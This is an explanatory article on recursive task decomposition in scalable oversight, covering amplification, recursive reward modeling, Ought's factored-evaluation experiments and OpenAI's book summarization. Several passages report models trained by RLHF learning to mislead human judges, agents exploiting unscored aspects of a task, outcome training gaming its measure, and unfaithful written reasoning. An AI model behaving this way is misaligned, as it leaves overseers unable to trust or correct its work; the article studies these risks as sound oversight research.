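# Recursive task decomposition for evaluating AI output, and the effect of long-context models

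## Why long work is hard to judge, and the proposal to split it up

Recursive task decomposition is a method for judging work that is too long or too hard for one person to judge alone. A person or a program splits the work into parts, keeps splitting any part that is still too hard, and gives the small pieces to people or weaker models. Their answers then help someone judge the whole. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind proposed two versions in 2018 for training AI systems on tasks that their trainers could not check. Both belong to scalable oversight, the search for methods that give a reliable training signal or judgement on work that people cannot easily evaluate unaided. This work is still mostly research. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a leading AI developer using such methods in production.

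An AI developer might pay someone to say which of two summaries of a novel is better. Both are a page long and read well, but one gets the ending wrong. The judge has not read the novel and would have to read it to tell which. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) at OpenAI found that people took over 12 hours on average to read a book, and more than another hour to write a summary of it. When they split the same job into small tasks, one such task took less than a fiftieth of that time. Their project used enough labour for about 100,000 small tasks, and they estimated that the same hours would have produced summaries of at most 2,000 books.

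### What a bad comparison does to a model

Developers collect comparisons because people find it easier to say which of two outputs is better than to give either one a mark. From many such choices they train a reward model, which gives any new output a score. The standard recipe, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) sets it out, uses the Bradley–Terry model of preference. If output A has score a and output B has score b, the probability that a judge prefers A is

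e^a / (e^a + e^b)

The predicted probability that a person prefers one summary to another depends only on the difference between their scores. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives about 73% and a lead of three points gives about 95%. Training adjusts the scores to make the choices people made as probable as possible. The developer then improves the model that writes the summaries with reinforcement learning, a kind of training that makes high-scoring outputs more likely. From then on, the reward model grades most of the outputs, and people see only a small share of them.

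If the judge who hasn't read the novel guesses, her choices split evenly over many pairs, the best-fitting scores are equal, and the developer has paid for comparisons that carry no information. It is worse if she judges by what she can see, such as fluency or a confident tone. Her choices are then consistent, so the reward model learns to score those qualities, and reinforcement learning will produce more of them. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that Bradley–Terry scores in general represent whatever the judge based her choices on.

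Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured this effect in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They gave people three to ten minutes to decide whether a model's answer was correct, and compared the results before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback, the procedure just described. The training did not make the model better at the tasks, but the rate at which people approved wrong answers rose by 24.1% on questions about a text and by 18.3% on programming problems. Any budget for human labels limits judges' time in some way, so the time limit is a weak reason to dismiss the result, even though more patient judges might have done better.

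A developer also cannot rely on judges to flag the cases they are unsure of. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of 36 people overseeing AI coding agents, participants' confidence stayed about the same from task to task, while their success at finding defects varied widely. They ran tests and inspected outputs but never produced the one piece of evidence that would have exposed the defect.

### Length, expertise and trust

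Three different obstacles can put a judge in this position, and a remedy for one may do nothing for the others.

Summaries of the novel are hard to judge because the book is long, but any good reader could judge them after two days with it. Other work requires expertise, and a judge without it could read everything and still not know whether the work is good. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) gives machine code, a corporate network, a folded protein and the internal activations of a neural network as examples. It also includes cases where the effects arrive late, such as a new gene in an ecosystem, for which the judge mostly has to wait. Definitions of scalable oversight have tended to emphasize either limited time or limited expertise. Amodei and colleagues (2016) meant using limited human attention efficiently, whereas Bowman and colleagues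 (2022) meant supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the relevant skills.

A model could help with both obstacles by summarizing the novel or explaining the machine code. But it may make mistakes, or its training may have taught it to please the judge. A judge who cannot check the work will also have trouble checking the model's summary or explanation.

The distinction between the three matters when assessing any claim that newer models have made decomposition unnecessary. A model with a large enough context window (the largest number of tokens, or word pieces, it can process in one call) can take in the entire novel, so length is no obstacle for it. But the person still has not read the book and now has to rely on the model's account of it.

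### Two proposals from 2018

In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) proposed iterated amplification, which uses a person, H, and a model in training, X. To answer a question, H asks X a smaller question that would help, reads the reply, and then asks another. After a fixed number of these, H answers the original question. X is then trained to give the same answer directly, without H's help.

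At first the model, X, answers at random, so the human, H, can only produce answers as good as H's unaided work. X learns to imitate H's answers to easy questions. H can then use X for the easy parts of slightly harder questions, X learns those answers too, and the range of questions X can answer widens. At each stage H and X together do a little better than X alone, so X always has something to learn from. To reduce H's work, another model learns to imitate how H splits questions and combines answers, and it generates most of the training data.

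OpenAI's post on the method, *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018), gives the example of defending a network of servers and routers. A person might split this into considering attacks on the servers, attacks on the routers, and ways the two might interact. After enough splitting, someone has to judge whether one line of a log file looks suspicious. The method needs people who can break a piece of work into smaller components and carry out the smallest ones.

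Christiano and colleagues also considered questions about a document too large for H to read. H would look only at small parts of it, and they hoped the subquestions would depend on less and less of the text, down to isolated facts. X, however, read the entire input, and training discarded the tree of subquestions, so the finished model might solve the problem in a quite different, more holistic way. At least in this version, then, splitting was a way to supervise the model, and they aimed for a model that could read everything at once.

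Leike and colleagues, most of them at DeepMind, proposed recursive reward modeling, which keeps the reward model but gives the human judge help. A developer trains a first agent, A₁, on a task people can judge. A₁ then helps people judge the work of a more capable agent, A₂, which helps them judge A₃, and so on. For an agent that writes fantasy novels, the helpers would summarize the plot and character development, check spelling and grammar, and assess the flow of the prose. Most educated people could do any of these jobs, so people can train the helpers with ordinary reward modeling. The scheme assumes that, for many tasks, evaluating a result is easier than producing it.

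Amplification splits the question and produces an answer for X to copy. Recursive reward modeling lets the agent write the novel in any way and splits only the evaluation, which produces a score. The two methods overlap in practice. Leike and colleagues described recursive reward modeling as a form of amplification, and Christiano and colleagues expected that many real applications would learn a reward from the combined work of H and X.

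The difference affects how good the split has to be. For amplification, Christiano and colleagues required only that the subanswers help somewhat. If ten copies of X working together do 10% better than one, X can learn from them. Leike and colleagues needed the split to be exhaustive, because an agent that maximizes a score may do anything with an aspect that nobody scores. If no helper checks the fantasy novel for plagiarism, for example, the agent can score well by copying a good book. They suggested having one agent propose how to split the evaluation and another point out what the proposal omits.

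Amplification most directly addresses the problem of length. It helps with work that takes expertise to judge only if expert questions break down into ones a layperson can answer. Recursive reward modeling was aimed at expertise at least as much as length, with helpers that can interpret technical material for the judge. To make helpers trustworthy, both proposals rely on the order of training, in which every helper has learned an easier job under supervision that traces back to a person. Christiano and colleagues saw an advantage over human organizations in that copies of X have no conflicting interests to manage, since each is trained only to solve the problem it gets, but this assumes that the training worked, which is in doubt. Leike and colleagues were more guarded and left open whether small mistakes in one agent grow into larger ones in the next.

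### Decompose and respond

Wu and colleagues, who later applied these ideas to whole books, reduced the procedure to two operations. The first is decomposing a task, which means asking for the answers to a set of simpler tasks, and the second is responding, which means answering the original task with or without answers to simpler ones.

Their example is the task "Write a research report on climate change interventions". The person given this task decomposes it by asking for a list of the most promising interventions. Making the list is still too large a task, so the person assigned to it decomposes it again, asking how effective it is to reduce food waste and how nations might coordinate to avoid a tragedy of the commons. If these two questions are small enough for someone to answer directly from the sources, they are leaf tasks. The person making the list uses the answers to write it, then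 passes it to the person writing the report. Writing the list and writing the report are composition tasks, because their input is the answers from the level below. In the general version of the procedure, each person sends requests one at a time, so that a later question can depend on an earlier reply.

Each person in this tree has little to read. Someone comparing two drafts of the list can consult a few short answers instead of a research literature. Splitting up the task therefore reduces the reading, but it is less certain to reduce the expertise needed. Judging how effective it is to reduce food waste takes a specialist until someone finds a way to split that question into ones that non-specialists can answer. If the answer on food waste is wrong, the person comparing the drafts is unlikely to notice.

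### The experiments of 2018

Christiano and colleagues tested amplification on five algorithmic puzzles. In each, the model X received a large structure, such as a graph with 64 vertices, and had to answer questions about it. A short program stood in for the human H.

| Puzzle | Question | How the program split it | Calls to the program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation powering | Where does an element end up after up to 64 rounds of the same shuffle? | Ask about half as many rounds, twice over | 7,000 |
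| Sequential assignments | What is the value of this variable? | Look up its definition, then ask for the variables it uses | 6,000 |
| Union find | What label does this vertex's tree carry? | Find a vertex on the way to the label, and ask from there | 20,000 |
| Shortest path | How far is it from one vertex to another? | Find the first step, ask the distance from there, add one | 24,000 |
| Wildcard search | What do the values matching a pattern add up to? | Fill the first blank with 0, then with 1, and add the two sums | 10,000 |

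To find where an element lands after 20 rounds, the program queries X for its position after 10 rounds, then queries X again for where that position lands after 10 more. The smallest subquestions are single look-ups, which always returned the right answer.

X learned all five puzzles almost as fast as a model trained on the true answers, using roughly twice the computation per question. The comparison model needed tens of millions of labelled examples, compared with the 6,000 to 24,000 calls per puzzle in the table. Mistakes did pass upward, but not enough to stop X from learning these puzzles. H and X together were slightly less accurate at each level than X alone was on questions one level shallower, because several subanswers all had to be right. If two subanswers are independent and each is right 95% of the time, both are right about 90% of the time.

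This is decent evidence that the training process works when the splitting is correct. However, the puzzles came with exact ways of splitting them, and Christiano and colleagues wrote that the results gave no evidence about whether people can split up interesting real tasks. The set-up also did not test a judge without expertise or a helper that misleads.

### Judging the parts without the whole

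The proposal assumes that people can judge the parts of a task without seeing the whole. The puzzles are designed to meet this assumption, but a mystery novel may not. Wu and colleagues point out that the importance of an early detail can become clear only much later, and someone judging a summary of the early chapter alone has no reason to mark the summary down for omitting it. Ought, a nonprofit that studied decomposition with human volunteers and paid workers, raised a similar worry about problems from the middle of a mathematics textbook, which a reader normally solves using concepts built up over the earlier pages.

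The splitting can include questions about how parts interact, as the server example does, but someone has to either suspect a particular interaction first or ask about every combination. A novel cut into 200 passages has 19,900 pairs of passages.

Splitting up work helps if each part is easier to judge than the whole, but this assumption is still disputed. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) objects that current methods expect one person to judge each subtask clearly and correctly, but experts will still disagree about some research subtasks. On this account, it is unknown whether the assumption holds for the research in question. Combining the parts can also mislead, because four findings that share a hidden flaw look like four independent reasons for confidence.

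Researchers still propose the method, sometimes for uses far from AI training. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) suggests it for checking a model's summary of 1,000 people's opinions. Part of that job seems well suited to splitting, since a checker can take one claim at a time and look for anyone who holds that view. Checking whether the summary gives each view fair weight is harder to split, because the answer depends on all 1,000 opinions together.

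## Ought's experiments and software, 2018 to 2023

From 2018, Ought tested whether people can judge the parts of a task without seeing the whole, and whether a group working this way could answer a question correctly. It called the idea factored cognition, which Ought's *Factored Cognition* defines as breaking reasoning tasks down into many small and mostly independent ones. Ought used human participants because language models were still too weak to do the work, and it planned to automate the participants' part later.

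### Splitting up the task

Ought built a web application called Mosaic for these experiments. A participant opens a workspace that holds one question and either answers it or writes subquestions, each of which gets its own workspace. Ought (2018) described the first version in July of that year. It could not divide work among several people, and Ought had tried it only informally, with one person filling in the whole tree. Such a trial is a weak test of factored cognition, because someone who answers her own subquestion remembers why she asked it.

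By December Ought had added a scheduler, which kept two people from working in the same workspace and made sure subquestions were settled before their parent questions. Ought then ran seven one-hour sessions, each with seven to ten participants from OpenAI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and similar organizations. In all but one session, participants worked on reading-comprehension questions from the SAT, the American college entrance test. They usually had 90 seconds per workspace. Ought came to think that this time pressure made the problems harder than necessary, and that it would be better to limit text, for example to 400 characters in and out of each workspace.

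Questions that take one person five to ten minutes took a group at least one to two hours, or about twelve times as long. Since the sessions lasted an hour, participants finished only a few questions. Ought believed they could have solved many or all of them with more time. To save time, it introduced "oracles", participants who could read everything and answered the subquestions that people could obviously split further. The other participants could then work on the subquestions where it was doubtful whether people could do this.

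In a looser experiment called Relay, people worked one after another on mathematics and programming puzzles. Each had ten minutes and left notes for the next person. Ninety-eight people signed up, and they solved four of 40 puzzles in 281 attempts. Ought regarded all of this as practice in running such experiments. It tentatively concluded that factored cognition seemed "neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard".

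### Splitting up the judgement

In March 2019 Ought switched from splitting up tasks to splitting up the evaluation of other people's answers. For example, instead of listing the nouns in a sentence, a participant might say which of two lists was better.

Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) gives several reasons for the change. If experts, human or machine, can already answer a question well, there is no need to rebuild their ability from small steps. Checking an answer is often easier than finding one, as with a Sudoku. Splitting up any task of interest had also produced enormous trees of subtasks. A comparison between two answers can serve as a reward for training a model, whereas a worked example shows good behaviour but not how bad a given departure from it is. The change moved Ought from iterated amplification towards recursive reward modeling.

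In the new experiments, a weak judge supervised two better-informed experts. The judge had to decide what a reviewer thought of an album, but she could read at most 650 characters and so never saw the whole review. The experts had read it and gave different answers. One was honest, and the other tried to get a wrong answer accepted. Neither could misquote the review or misstate where a quotation came from.

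The judge could ask up to six questions before choosing. Both experts answered each question, and another judge with the same reading limit decided which answer was honest. That judge could ask questions too, and the process ended when a judge chose without asking any. Any of these judges could have understood the review if allowed to read it, so the experiment tested the obstacles of length and trust, but not expertise.

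By October 2019 Ought had not shown that judges could reliably find the honest answer. It had hoped participants would discover good ways to question the experts by playing the game, but many of their strategies worked only for album reviews or exploited the rules. People also made avoidable mistakes, so Ought planned to give each subtask to several people and let them vote. The trees of subquestions still grew too large. One ran for over two months, with 42 subquestions and 195 assignments among 22 people, and never produced an answer to the original question. Ought then had the two experts agree on a single branch to explore and concede the rest.

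### Film reviews, one step at a time

In its next experiment, Ought replaced free questioning with short written arguments, and it published the results in January 2020 as *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*. An expert read a film review and wrote a claim about it that they considered at least 90% likely to be true or at least 90% likely to be false. The expert then built the best case for the claim, true or not, from subclaims and quotations. A second expert added quotations that undermined each step.

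Every argument came in three versions. At depth 0, judges saw only the claim. At depth 1, they saw the claim with up to 200 characters of quotations for it and 200 against. At depth 2, the argument had a middle layer of subclaims. Some judges saw one subclaim with its quotations and estimated how likely it was to be true. Others saw the main claim with up to 400 characters of subclaims and 200 of opposing quotations, and estimated how likely the claim was if all the subclaims were true. No judge saw the review, which could be up to 5,000 characters long. In debate, a related method in which two sides argue before a judge, the judge usually reads the entire exchange.

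One tree concerned a film that China had banned. The main claim was that the reviewer was glad the film's political statement had reached the world despite the ban. It had four subclaims, here slightly shortened:

- the reviewer emphasizes the film's political statements about Chinese history
- the reviewer emphasizes its criticism of Chinese Communism
- the reviewer describes its politically charged reception
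- the reviewer is excited that the film is spreading despite the ban.

Judges therefore had five steps to assess: the four subclaims and the inference from them to the main claim. The main claim was false because the reviewer was excited that the film's artistic treatment of history was spreading, and none of the subclaims identified which aspect of the film he was glad about. The judges missed this gap, and the second expert could not point it out because rebuttals had to be quotations from the review and none expressed the flaw.

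To combine the judges' estimates, Ought chose a percentile and a threshold. If four judges rate a step at 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%, the 25th percentile is 17.5%, and the step passes if that figure is above the threshold. A low percentile gives more weight to the sceptics. Ought counted a claim as true only if every step passed, which is a strict rule for long arguments. If each sound step has a 90% chance of passing, independently of the others, a sound argument with five steps passes only 59% of the time.

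Ought built 51 trees and collected at least four judgements on every step for 49 of them. Of those 49, 24 had true claims and 25 had false ones. It gathered 826 judgements at depth 0, 344 at depth 1 and 1,552 at depth 2. Judges who saw only the claim gave a median estimate of 50% for both true and false claims, and when they had to choose, they judged 20 of the 51 claims correctly. For each depth, Ought then searched for the percentile and threshold that accepted the most true claims while keeping precision (the share of accepted claims that were true) above 80%.

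| | Depth 0 | Depth 1 | Depth 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True claims accepted | 2 of 25 | 9 of 25 | 10 of 24 |
| False claims accepted | 0 of 26 | 2 of 26 | 1 of 25 |
| Precision | 100% | 82% | 91% |
| All claims classified correctly | 55% | 65% | 69% |

Judges did better with evidence than without it, even though rival experts had chosen the evidence. But the results give almost no support for splitting the argument further. A single judgement on a few quotations (depth 1) did nearly as well as a tree of four or five steps (depth 2), and some depth-2 judges had more text to read. Ought acknowledged that its results did not show whether the two depths differed.

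The figures also depend heavily on settings that Ought chose after seeing the data. At depth 2, two other settings gave accuracies of 67% and 55%. The setting in the table compared the 1st percentile of the ratings, which is close to the lowest rating any judge gave, with a threshold of 23%. Trees averaged about 32 judgements each, so a claim passed only if almost no one rated any step below 23%. This rejected nearly all the false claims, but also 14 of the 24 true ones.

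### What the judges found hard

The judges disagreed widely about the same steps and tended to believe what they read. Their average rating was usually above 50% even for claims the experts had written to be false. Ought examined the errors under a less extreme setting, the 25th percentile with a threshold of 50%, where nine false claims passed and 12 true claims failed.

In eight of the nine false claims that passed, judges did not notice that part of the claim had no evidence, as with the banned film. In eight of the nine, the individual steps were also too complex. Figurative language also caused problems. One false claim described a film's characters as high-school activists. In the quotations, the reviewer called them "rich kids" and "slumming brats", meaning immature people in their twenties, but the details that made this clear were scattered through the review.

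The true claims that failed often depended on indirect evidence. In one review, the critic praised a film by recounting the small humiliations its heroine suffers, and no single sentence reveals much about the film's quality. A judge who sees only 200 characters of quotations may not be able to tell that the critic liked the film, though this is clear from the whole paragraph. Mistakes by the experts who built the arguments contributed to eight of the 12 failures.

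Ought listed further weaknesses in the experiment. Its own employees, who knew the experiment's purpose, wrote both the claims and the arguments, and were told to choose claims that suited depth-2 trees. The claims stayed close to the text, so the results may not carry over to claims that need more inference. Some participants judged several steps of the same tree, although Ought tried to prevent this and discarded judgements from people who said it had affected them. The instructions also changed slightly during the experiment. Ought expected larger trees, and rebuttals in the expert's own words, to improve the results, but had tested neither.

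### From experiments to a product

Ought later said that its factored evaluation experiments ended at the end of 2019, shortly before it published these results. Owain Evans announced them on the forum LessWrong in *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments* (2020). Wei Dai, another researcher, later asked there whether this was the final update and what it implied for alignment schemes of this kind.

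In a public question-and-answer session in August 2022, Ought gave at least part of its reason for moving from experiments to a product. Ought said that choosing the right task had felt about as hard as choosing the right method, and that when an experiment failed, it was hard to tell which choice had caused the failure. The findings "seemed brittle and highly dependent on assumptions about the task". A product would supply real tasks from real users. This is a sensible reason for the change, but it doesn't settle whether factored cognition works.

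Ought had already tried to automate parts of the process. In 2019 it trained GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, to break up questions such as "Where is the end of the river that originates in Shannon Pot?", look up the parts on Google, and combine the answers. The system got about 30% of such questions right.

The research group EleutherAI tested the idea on arithmetic with GPT-3, a larger successor. When the model worked through nested sums one step at a time, it was right 66% of the time at the simplest level, against 15% when it answered directly. Two levels deeper, the figures were 17% and 2%. Accuracy for a branching version with separate subquestions fell from 22% to 1% over the same range, although some of the worked examples in its prompt contained errors such as 35 + 38 = 76. On mathematical word problems, where the individual steps were hard, splitting the problem left the model's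 accuracy close to chance. The gains thus depended on steps the model could nearly always get right, because one mistake was enough to make the answer wrong.

Ought's product, Elicit, began as a tool for forecasters and became an assistant for finding and reading academic papers. About 1,500 people a month used it in 2021, and about 10,000 a month by August 2022. Ought explained the design using the question of whether a study was double-blind, meaning that neither the participants nor the researchers knew who was getting the treatment. Elicit might split this into whether the participants were blinded and whether the researchers were. The first question leads to whether the study used a placebo, which leads to whether a given paragraph mentions one. A model answers this last question with a level of confidence and points to the relevant phrases, which a user can check in seconds.

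Ought saw Elicit as a case of process supervision, which judges the steps a system takes to reach an answer, whereas outcome supervision judges only the final answer. The outcome of a long-range forecast arrives too late to train on, so in Ought's view only the process can be judged. Ought also feared that systems trained on outcomes would learn to game the measure, and that developers would find it hard to abandon such training once they had built everything around it. In 2022 it thought either approach might dominate.

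### Iterated decomposition

*Iterated Decomposition* (Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues, 2023) describes how Ought built such programs. A developer starts with the simplest split that might work, runs it on papers for which experts have written correct answers, and finds the cases it gets wrong. She then looks for the step that failed and improves it by splitting it again, supplying more context or changing the prompt. She repeats this until the program is good enough or the budget runs out.

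Finding the step that failed takes a lot of work when a program calls a model hundreds of times, so Ought released a free tool, the Interactive Composition Explorer (ICE), which records the input and output of every call and displays them as a tree. If a program misses a placebo, the developer can see whether it picked the wrong paragraph or misread the right one.

Reppert and colleagues applied the workflow to three problems from Elicit. The first was to find out whether a medical trial had used a placebo and, if so, what it was. The second was to list a paper's experiments and the groups of participants in each, and to report how well each group had kept to its treatment. The third was to answer questions from QASPER, a public collection of questions about language processing papers. For all three, they started with Elicit's existing method, which ranked a paper's paragraphs and had a model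 answer from the top one.

| Task | Test cases | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was there a placebo? | 48 | 71% | 98% |
| What was the placebo? | 20 | 25% | 65% |
| Which experiments did the paper report? | 50 | 40% | 70% |
| Which groups did each experiment have? | 50 | 55% | 86% |
| How well did each group keep to its treatment? | 135 | 53% | 70% |
| QASPER questions | 100 | 38% | 69% |

On the placebo question, Elicit had missed 14 placebos, each time because it had not selected the paragraph that most clearly mentioned the placebo. The new program asked the question of every paragraph and combined the answers. It also imitated expert reasoning by identifying the groups in the trial and asking whether one had received a placebo. The ICE traces showed that almost all the improvement came from reading every paragraph and almost none from the expert-like reasoning. A simple search for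 words such as "placebo" and "open-label" scored 94%, but it could describe the placebo in only 10% of cases.

For the questions about experiments and groups, the main problem was again to find the right passages. The new program gave a model each paragraph and measured how probable it found the sentence "The answer to the question is not mentioned in the excerpt". Reppert and colleagues scored a paragraph by

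exp( (1/t) × Σ log pᵢ )

where t is the number of tokens in that sentence and pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the i-th token after reading the ones before it. This is the geometric mean of the probabilities. A low score meant that the paragraph probably did contain an answer. For the question about keeping to treatment, the share of relevant paragraphs that the program found rose from 9% to 76%.

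Better selection raised accuracy on that question from 53% to 61%. Showing the model worked examples of good answers, which is unrelated to decomposition, raised it further to 70%. The same program then worked on QASPER without redesign. Selection raised accuracy there from 38% to 55%, and examples raised it to 69%. This is some evidence that the program was not tailored to medical trials, though all the test sets were small.

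Reppert and colleagues wrote that their decompositions helped mostly by letting the model make better use of a long text. When they put the paper into the prompt without decomposing the task, the model scored 69% on whether there was a placebo and 30% on what the placebo was, well below its scores with decomposition. A model with a longer usable context, meaning the length of text with which it can still do a task reliably, might have closed much of that gap without decomposition. The case studies also could not show whether decomposition helps people judge work they cannot check, because the developers already had the correct answers.

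They believed that process supervision was ahead for the time being because models were too weak to do complex tasks in one call. Without better infrastructure, they predicted, outcome-based training "will eventually crush process supervision performance-wise". They hoped that tools like ICE would help prevent this, and that models would in time design and debug the task decompositions themselves. If outcome-based training did win, that alone would not show that better tools could have prevented it.

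### Whether the written steps are the real ones

Judging a model's process only helps if the steps it writes down are the ones that led to its answer. Researchers call such reasoning faithful. In *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) tested whether splitting a question into subquestions makes a model's reasoning more faithful. All but one of them worked at Anthropic, and they used a model built on the same base as Claude 1.3.

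The model answered multiple-choice questions, such as whether the bands LostAlone and Guster had the same number of members. With ordinary chain of thought, the model reasons step by step and then answers, all in one call. With chain-of-thought decomposition, it writes subquestions and answers them, also in one call. Factored decomposition sends each subquestion to a separate call that does not include the original question. One call might count the members of LostAlone and another those of Guster. A last call then answers the original question from the list of subanswers.

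Radhakrishnan and colleagues ran three tests of faithfulness. In the first two, they cut the reasoning short or inserted a mistake into it, either of which should change the final answer if the model was relying on the reasoning. In the third, they added misleading cues, such as a user suggesting a wrong answer, and measured the change in accuracy. The figures are averages over four sets of 300 questions.

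| | Chain of thought | Chain-of-thought decomposition | Factored decomposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 86.0% | 85.6% | 81.8% |
| Sensitivity to shortened reasoning | 10.8 | 11.7 | 20.5 |
| Sensitivity to inserted mistakes | 9.6 | 28.7 | 33.6 |
| Change in accuracy with misleading cues, in points | −11.3 | −16.0 | −3.6 |

Factored decomposition did best on all three tests of faithfulness but lost some accuracy. With a few examples and no written reasoning, the model scored 79.7%, so factored decomposition kept about a third of chain of thought's improvement over that baseline. The separate calls seem to matter more than the question-and-answer format, because single-call decomposition did worse than ordinary chain of thought when given misleading cues. A user's suggestion cannot influence a call that doesn't include it. However, the last call includes the original question,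 and the model can still disregard subanswers that conflict with the suggestion. Sensitivity to mistakes also has a drawback, since a model that really relies on its subanswers will go wrong when one of them is wrong.

Later research has also looked for other ways to make reasoning faithful. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026), a paper on measuring faithfulness, still lists answering subproblems separately as one way to improve it. But *Lie to Me* (2026) cites a comparison in which reasoning models, which learn to work through a problem at length before answering, were substantially more faithful than ordinary models without splitting questions into subproblems. That comparison used only one kind of misleading cue on one set of questions. *Position* (2026), which argues for training models to be consistent with themselves, warns that chains of thought are still not guaranteed to be faithful.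 According to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), gains on one measure may also not appear on another. This caution applies to the 2023 results too, which came from one model.

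## How OpenAI trained a model to summarize books in pieces

The purpose of the 2018 proposals was to train a model on people's judgements of the parts of a task. Wu and colleagues did this in September 2021, which none of the earlier trials had done. Paid workers wrote and compared summaries of small pieces of books, mostly novels, and a version of GPT-3 learned from their work to summarize whole books.

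OpenAI's *Summarizing books with human feedback* (2021) gives two reasons for summarizing books in pieces. GPT-3 could process only 2,048 tokens in one call, and the books averaged over 100,000 words, so a whole book did not fit. The workers could read a whole book, but it took them many hours.

Wu and colleagues chose fiction because they expected it to be the hardest kind of book to summarize. A sentence in a novel usually reports a small event, so copying out the most important sentences does not convey the plot.

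### From 200 passages to one summary

A program splits each book by length, without regard to its plot. If a text is short enough, the model summarizes it. Otherwise, the program cuts it into pieces of similar length, at paragraph breaks where possible, and repeats the process on each piece. A random seed shifts the cuts, so two runs on the same book can give different pieces and different summaries. Another set of rules removes the publisher's material at the front and back.

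The result is a tree. Wu and colleagues describe a task's position in it by its height, the number of steps down to the furthest leaf below it, and its depth, the number of steps up to the final summary. Leaf tasks have height 0, and the final summary has depth 0. An average book makes a tree like this:

| Height | Tasks | What the model summarizes in each | Longest summary allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
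| 0 (leaves) | about 200 | about 600 tokens of the book | 128 tokens |
| 1 | about 20 | 10 to 13 leaf summaries | 192 tokens |
| 2 | about 3 | up to 8 summaries from height 1 | 384 tokens |
| 3 (final summary) | 1 | about 3 summaries from height 2 | 384 tokens |

The two figures of about 3 follow from the others, since 20 summaries in groups of at most eight make three groups. The whole book therefore takes about 224 calls to the model. The leaves cover about 120,000 tokens of text, and their summaries total at most 25,600 tokens. The 20 summaries above them total at most 3,840 tokens, and the three above those at most 1,152. Wu and colleagues aimed to shorten the text by a factor of five to ten at each step, though usually by less near the top. A few books needed four or more levels of composition tasks.

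Dynamically Typed's *OpenAI Summarizing Books* gives the figures for *Romeo and Juliet* from OpenAI's demonstration page. The model turned the play's 25,433 words into 72 summaries totaling 5,809 words, then into seven summaries totaling 692 words, and finally into one of 116 words. A reader who doubts a sentence in the final summary can look for its source in the seven summaries, then in the summaries that one of the seven was made from, and then in a page or so of the play.

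A model given only a passage from the middle of a novel lacks the context to identify the characters. Wu and colleagues therefore put earlier summaries from the same depth before each text, dropping the oldest when they didn't all fit. They also tried including the earlier text itself, but this did worse because it filled the context window too quickly.

The earlier summaries cover only a short stretch of the preceding text. A leaf task uses about 600 tokens for the passage and reserves 128 for the new summary. The remaining 1,320 tokens can hold ten full-length earlier summaries, which cover about a twentieth of the book. At height 1, a task that combines 13 full-length summaries has room for only one earlier summary. The model can therefore summarize the last chapter with no information about the first. Only the final task is certain to include information from both the opening and the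 ending, and by then the model has condensed each of them three times.

### The procedure as a program

Appendix A of the paper gives the procedure as two functions, one that decides whether to split a task and one that answers it. For books, they reduce to this:

```
earlier = one empty list of summaries for each depth

summarize(text, depth):
    if text is short enough:
        source = text                      # a leaf task
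    else:
        source = empty
        for each piece in split(text):     # a composition task
            add summarize(piece, depth + 1) to source

    summary = model(latest of earlier[depth], source)
    add summary to earlier[depth]
    return summary
```

The program first calls `summarize` on the whole book at depth 0, and that call finishes last. The program keeps splitting the text until it reaches the opening passage, summarizes that, and then summarizes the second passage with the first summary as context. When it has summarized every passage in a group, it joins those summaries, summarizes the combined text, and starts the next group.

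The input has the same format at every height: the earlier summaries, with separators between them, then the text to summarize, then "TL;DR:", internet shorthand for "too long; didn't read". The model's continuation is the summary. Because the tasks are alike, one model can do all of them. Wu and colleagues first trained separate models for heights 0 and 1, but found a single model worked better.

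Any language model can serve as `model` in this program. *BookAsSumQA* (2025) describes running the same kind of tree by prompting alone, on chunks of, for example, 2,048 tokens. The book project aimed to train `model` using people who had not read the book.

### Demonstrations, then comparisons

Wu and colleagues mostly followed the procedure that Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) used in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* to train models to summarize Reddit posts in fewer than 48 tokens. They also hired many of the same workers, whom both papers call labelers. In the Reddit project, the labelers agreed with the researchers about which summary was better 77% of the time, while the researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. This is reassuring about the labelers, but it also means careful readers often disagree about which summary of a single post is better.

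A composition task combines summaries that must be written before a worker can label the task. Wu and colleagues had their best current model write these summaries because paying people to do it would have cost too much. A worker then reads the input and writes a summary of it, called a demonstration. The model learns to predict the demonstrations word by word through ordinary supervised training.

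Next come the comparisons. The model writes two summaries of the same input, with some randomness so that they differ, and a worker chooses the better one. The instructions gave three main criteria:

- coverage, which means including everything important and leaving out small details
- accuracy, which means staying faithful to the text
- coherence, which means making sense to someone who has not read the text.

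Higher in the tree, workers could also reward abstraction, which meant describing larger themes and developments instead of listing events. They judged each summary only against the text the model had summarized, which in a composition task was other summaries, not the book.

Longer summaries can include more, so workers may come to prefer length itself. Stiennon and colleagues had found that length explained part of their models' apparent quality. Wu and colleagues asked workers to treat length as a budget. When comparing a 100-token summary with a 200-token one, workers were to choose the one that made better use of its budget.

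The reward model starts as a copy of the supervised model, with an added output that gives a single number. For each comparison, training reduces

loss = −log σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₀))

where x is the input, y₁ is the summary the worker preferred, y₀ is the other one, r is the reward model's score, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). This is the Bradley–Terry model again, since σ of the difference in scores is the predicted probability that the worker prefers y₁. If the reward model already puts y₁ one point ahead, the loss is about 0.31. If it puts y₁ one point behind, the loss is about 1.31, so training pushes harder on the comparisons it gets wrong.

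Reinforcement learning then adjusts the summarizing model to earn high scores. A model that chases the score without limit may drift into odd text that the reward model has never seen and scores badly, in the sense of wrongly. The reward therefore includes a penalty for moving away from the supervised model:

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log( p_new(y | x) / p_sup(y | x) )

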